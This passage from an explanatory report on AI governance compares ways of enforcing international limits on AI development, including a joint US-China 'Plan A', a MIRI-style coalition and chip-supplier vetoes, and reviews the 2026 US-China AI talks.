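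Low limits make the problem worse. MIRI's draft would require registration of clusters above 16 H100s, including some at military bases, whereas a regime that covered only clusters of 10,000 could leave most of those bases alone. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a country had complied would avoid the trade-off in principle, but each government would have to trust that the inspectors were competent and not working for its rival.

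### Designs for joint enforcement

| Design | Who would catch an enforcer cheating? | What if an enforcer leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | Nobody with the power to stop it | Enforcement ends |
| United States and China jointly (Plan A) | Each audits the other | Each can destroy the other's chips and expect to lose its own |
| Wider coalition (MIRI) | The United States and China, helped by other members' intelligence | The rest can coerce a small member, but hardly the United States or China |
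| Vetoes for states in the chip supply chain | Suppliers, if they have inspectors or intelligence of their own | Suppliers can cut off new chips, but existing ones keep running |

The newsletter *America First* examines whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since it is currently the only country that can produce a frontier model. Acting alone would avoid years of negotiation, but it would depend entirely on American self-restraint and could not last after another country caught up.

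Plan A gives the main roles to the United States and China, which would jointly control the chip supply and audit each other's data centers. *Introducing Plan A* calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The AI Futures Project calls the threat behind the deal "mutually assured compute destruction". Either side could destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own in return.

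The threat of mutual chip destruction is too large for most violations. Suppose carrying it out would do 100 units of harm to each country, while a breach does 5 units of harm to the victim. The victim would not retaliate, so the other country could commit one small breach after another. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access, which would be more credible. Mutual destruction is also limited to chips whose location is known, so a government with more hidden chips than its rival would end up with the larger stock and might want the destruction to happen.

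The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains how the American and Chinese governments could destroy each other's chips but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. The post suggests that settling disputes this way would mean regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also argues that probably no formal procedure would satisfy both governments, because neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

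The writer adds that the threat's trigger is no clearer than MAIM's, and that governments might use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips, and American leaders would consider this before signing.

The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left it loose. It offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one, and said that open research and the mutual threat would improve on the present even if governments had to handle each dispute without a set procedure. That may be true once a deal exists, but it does not answer the writer's point that governments would hesitate to sign without knowing how they would resolve their first serious dispute.

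Mutual audits also fail if the two enforcers cheat together. Plan A would let people use some AI systems without leaving a record, but it includes no penalty if the United States and China both drop this protection. A commenter on the post argued that whoever carries out such a plan will always prefer a version that gives them more power. The AI Futures Project answered that its plan at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it, which should make abuse harder.

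MIRI's wider coalition would have more governments to look for violations and share the burden of a response, but its ability to act would depend on its voting rule. If five leading members each had a 90 percent chance of supporting a justified punishment, independently of the others, a unanimity rule would approve it 59 percent of the time and a simple majority rule 99 percent. But a majority that included only one of the two largest powers could not safely coerce the other, whatever the treaty allowed. The coalition could survive the departure of Brazil or Japan, but if China left, the remaining members would be back in an arms race or facing a nuclear-armed state.

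A third possibility is to give a veto over new chips to each country that controls an essential step in making them, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Each could act without anyone's permission, so even the United States could lose its supply. If five suppliers decided independently and each had a 30 percent chance of cutting off a guilty great power, the chance that at least one would do so would be 83 percent. Suppliers could also misuse the veto. If each had a 5 percent chance in any year of stopping supplies for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, the chance of at least one wrongful stoppage that year would be 23 percent.

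The suppliers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Netherlands restricted sales of chip-making machines to China after American pressure. They could hardly enforce the rules as strictly against the United States as against other countries. China is building its own chip industry and would become harder to punish each year. A cutoff also leaves existing chips running, so this design would work better against a slow violation than against a final dash. It could still help alongside a US-Chinese deal, because it would give smaller countries some influence over two enforcers who might otherwise ignore them.

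### Where US-Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

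Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and Chinese governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

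At the meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump spoke against global AI rules on the same trip, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

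These positions fit the idea that the country in the lead has less reason to want a deal, though Xi's appeal for coordination falls far short of accepting American inspectors. Some American analysts oppose any deal. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why both countries are investing so much in it.

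Daley describes a more modest agreement that might suit the United States and China while neither is sure of a lasting lead. Each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. The incident channel is a small step in that direction, since the governments could use it to ask about a suspicious data center before accusing anyone.
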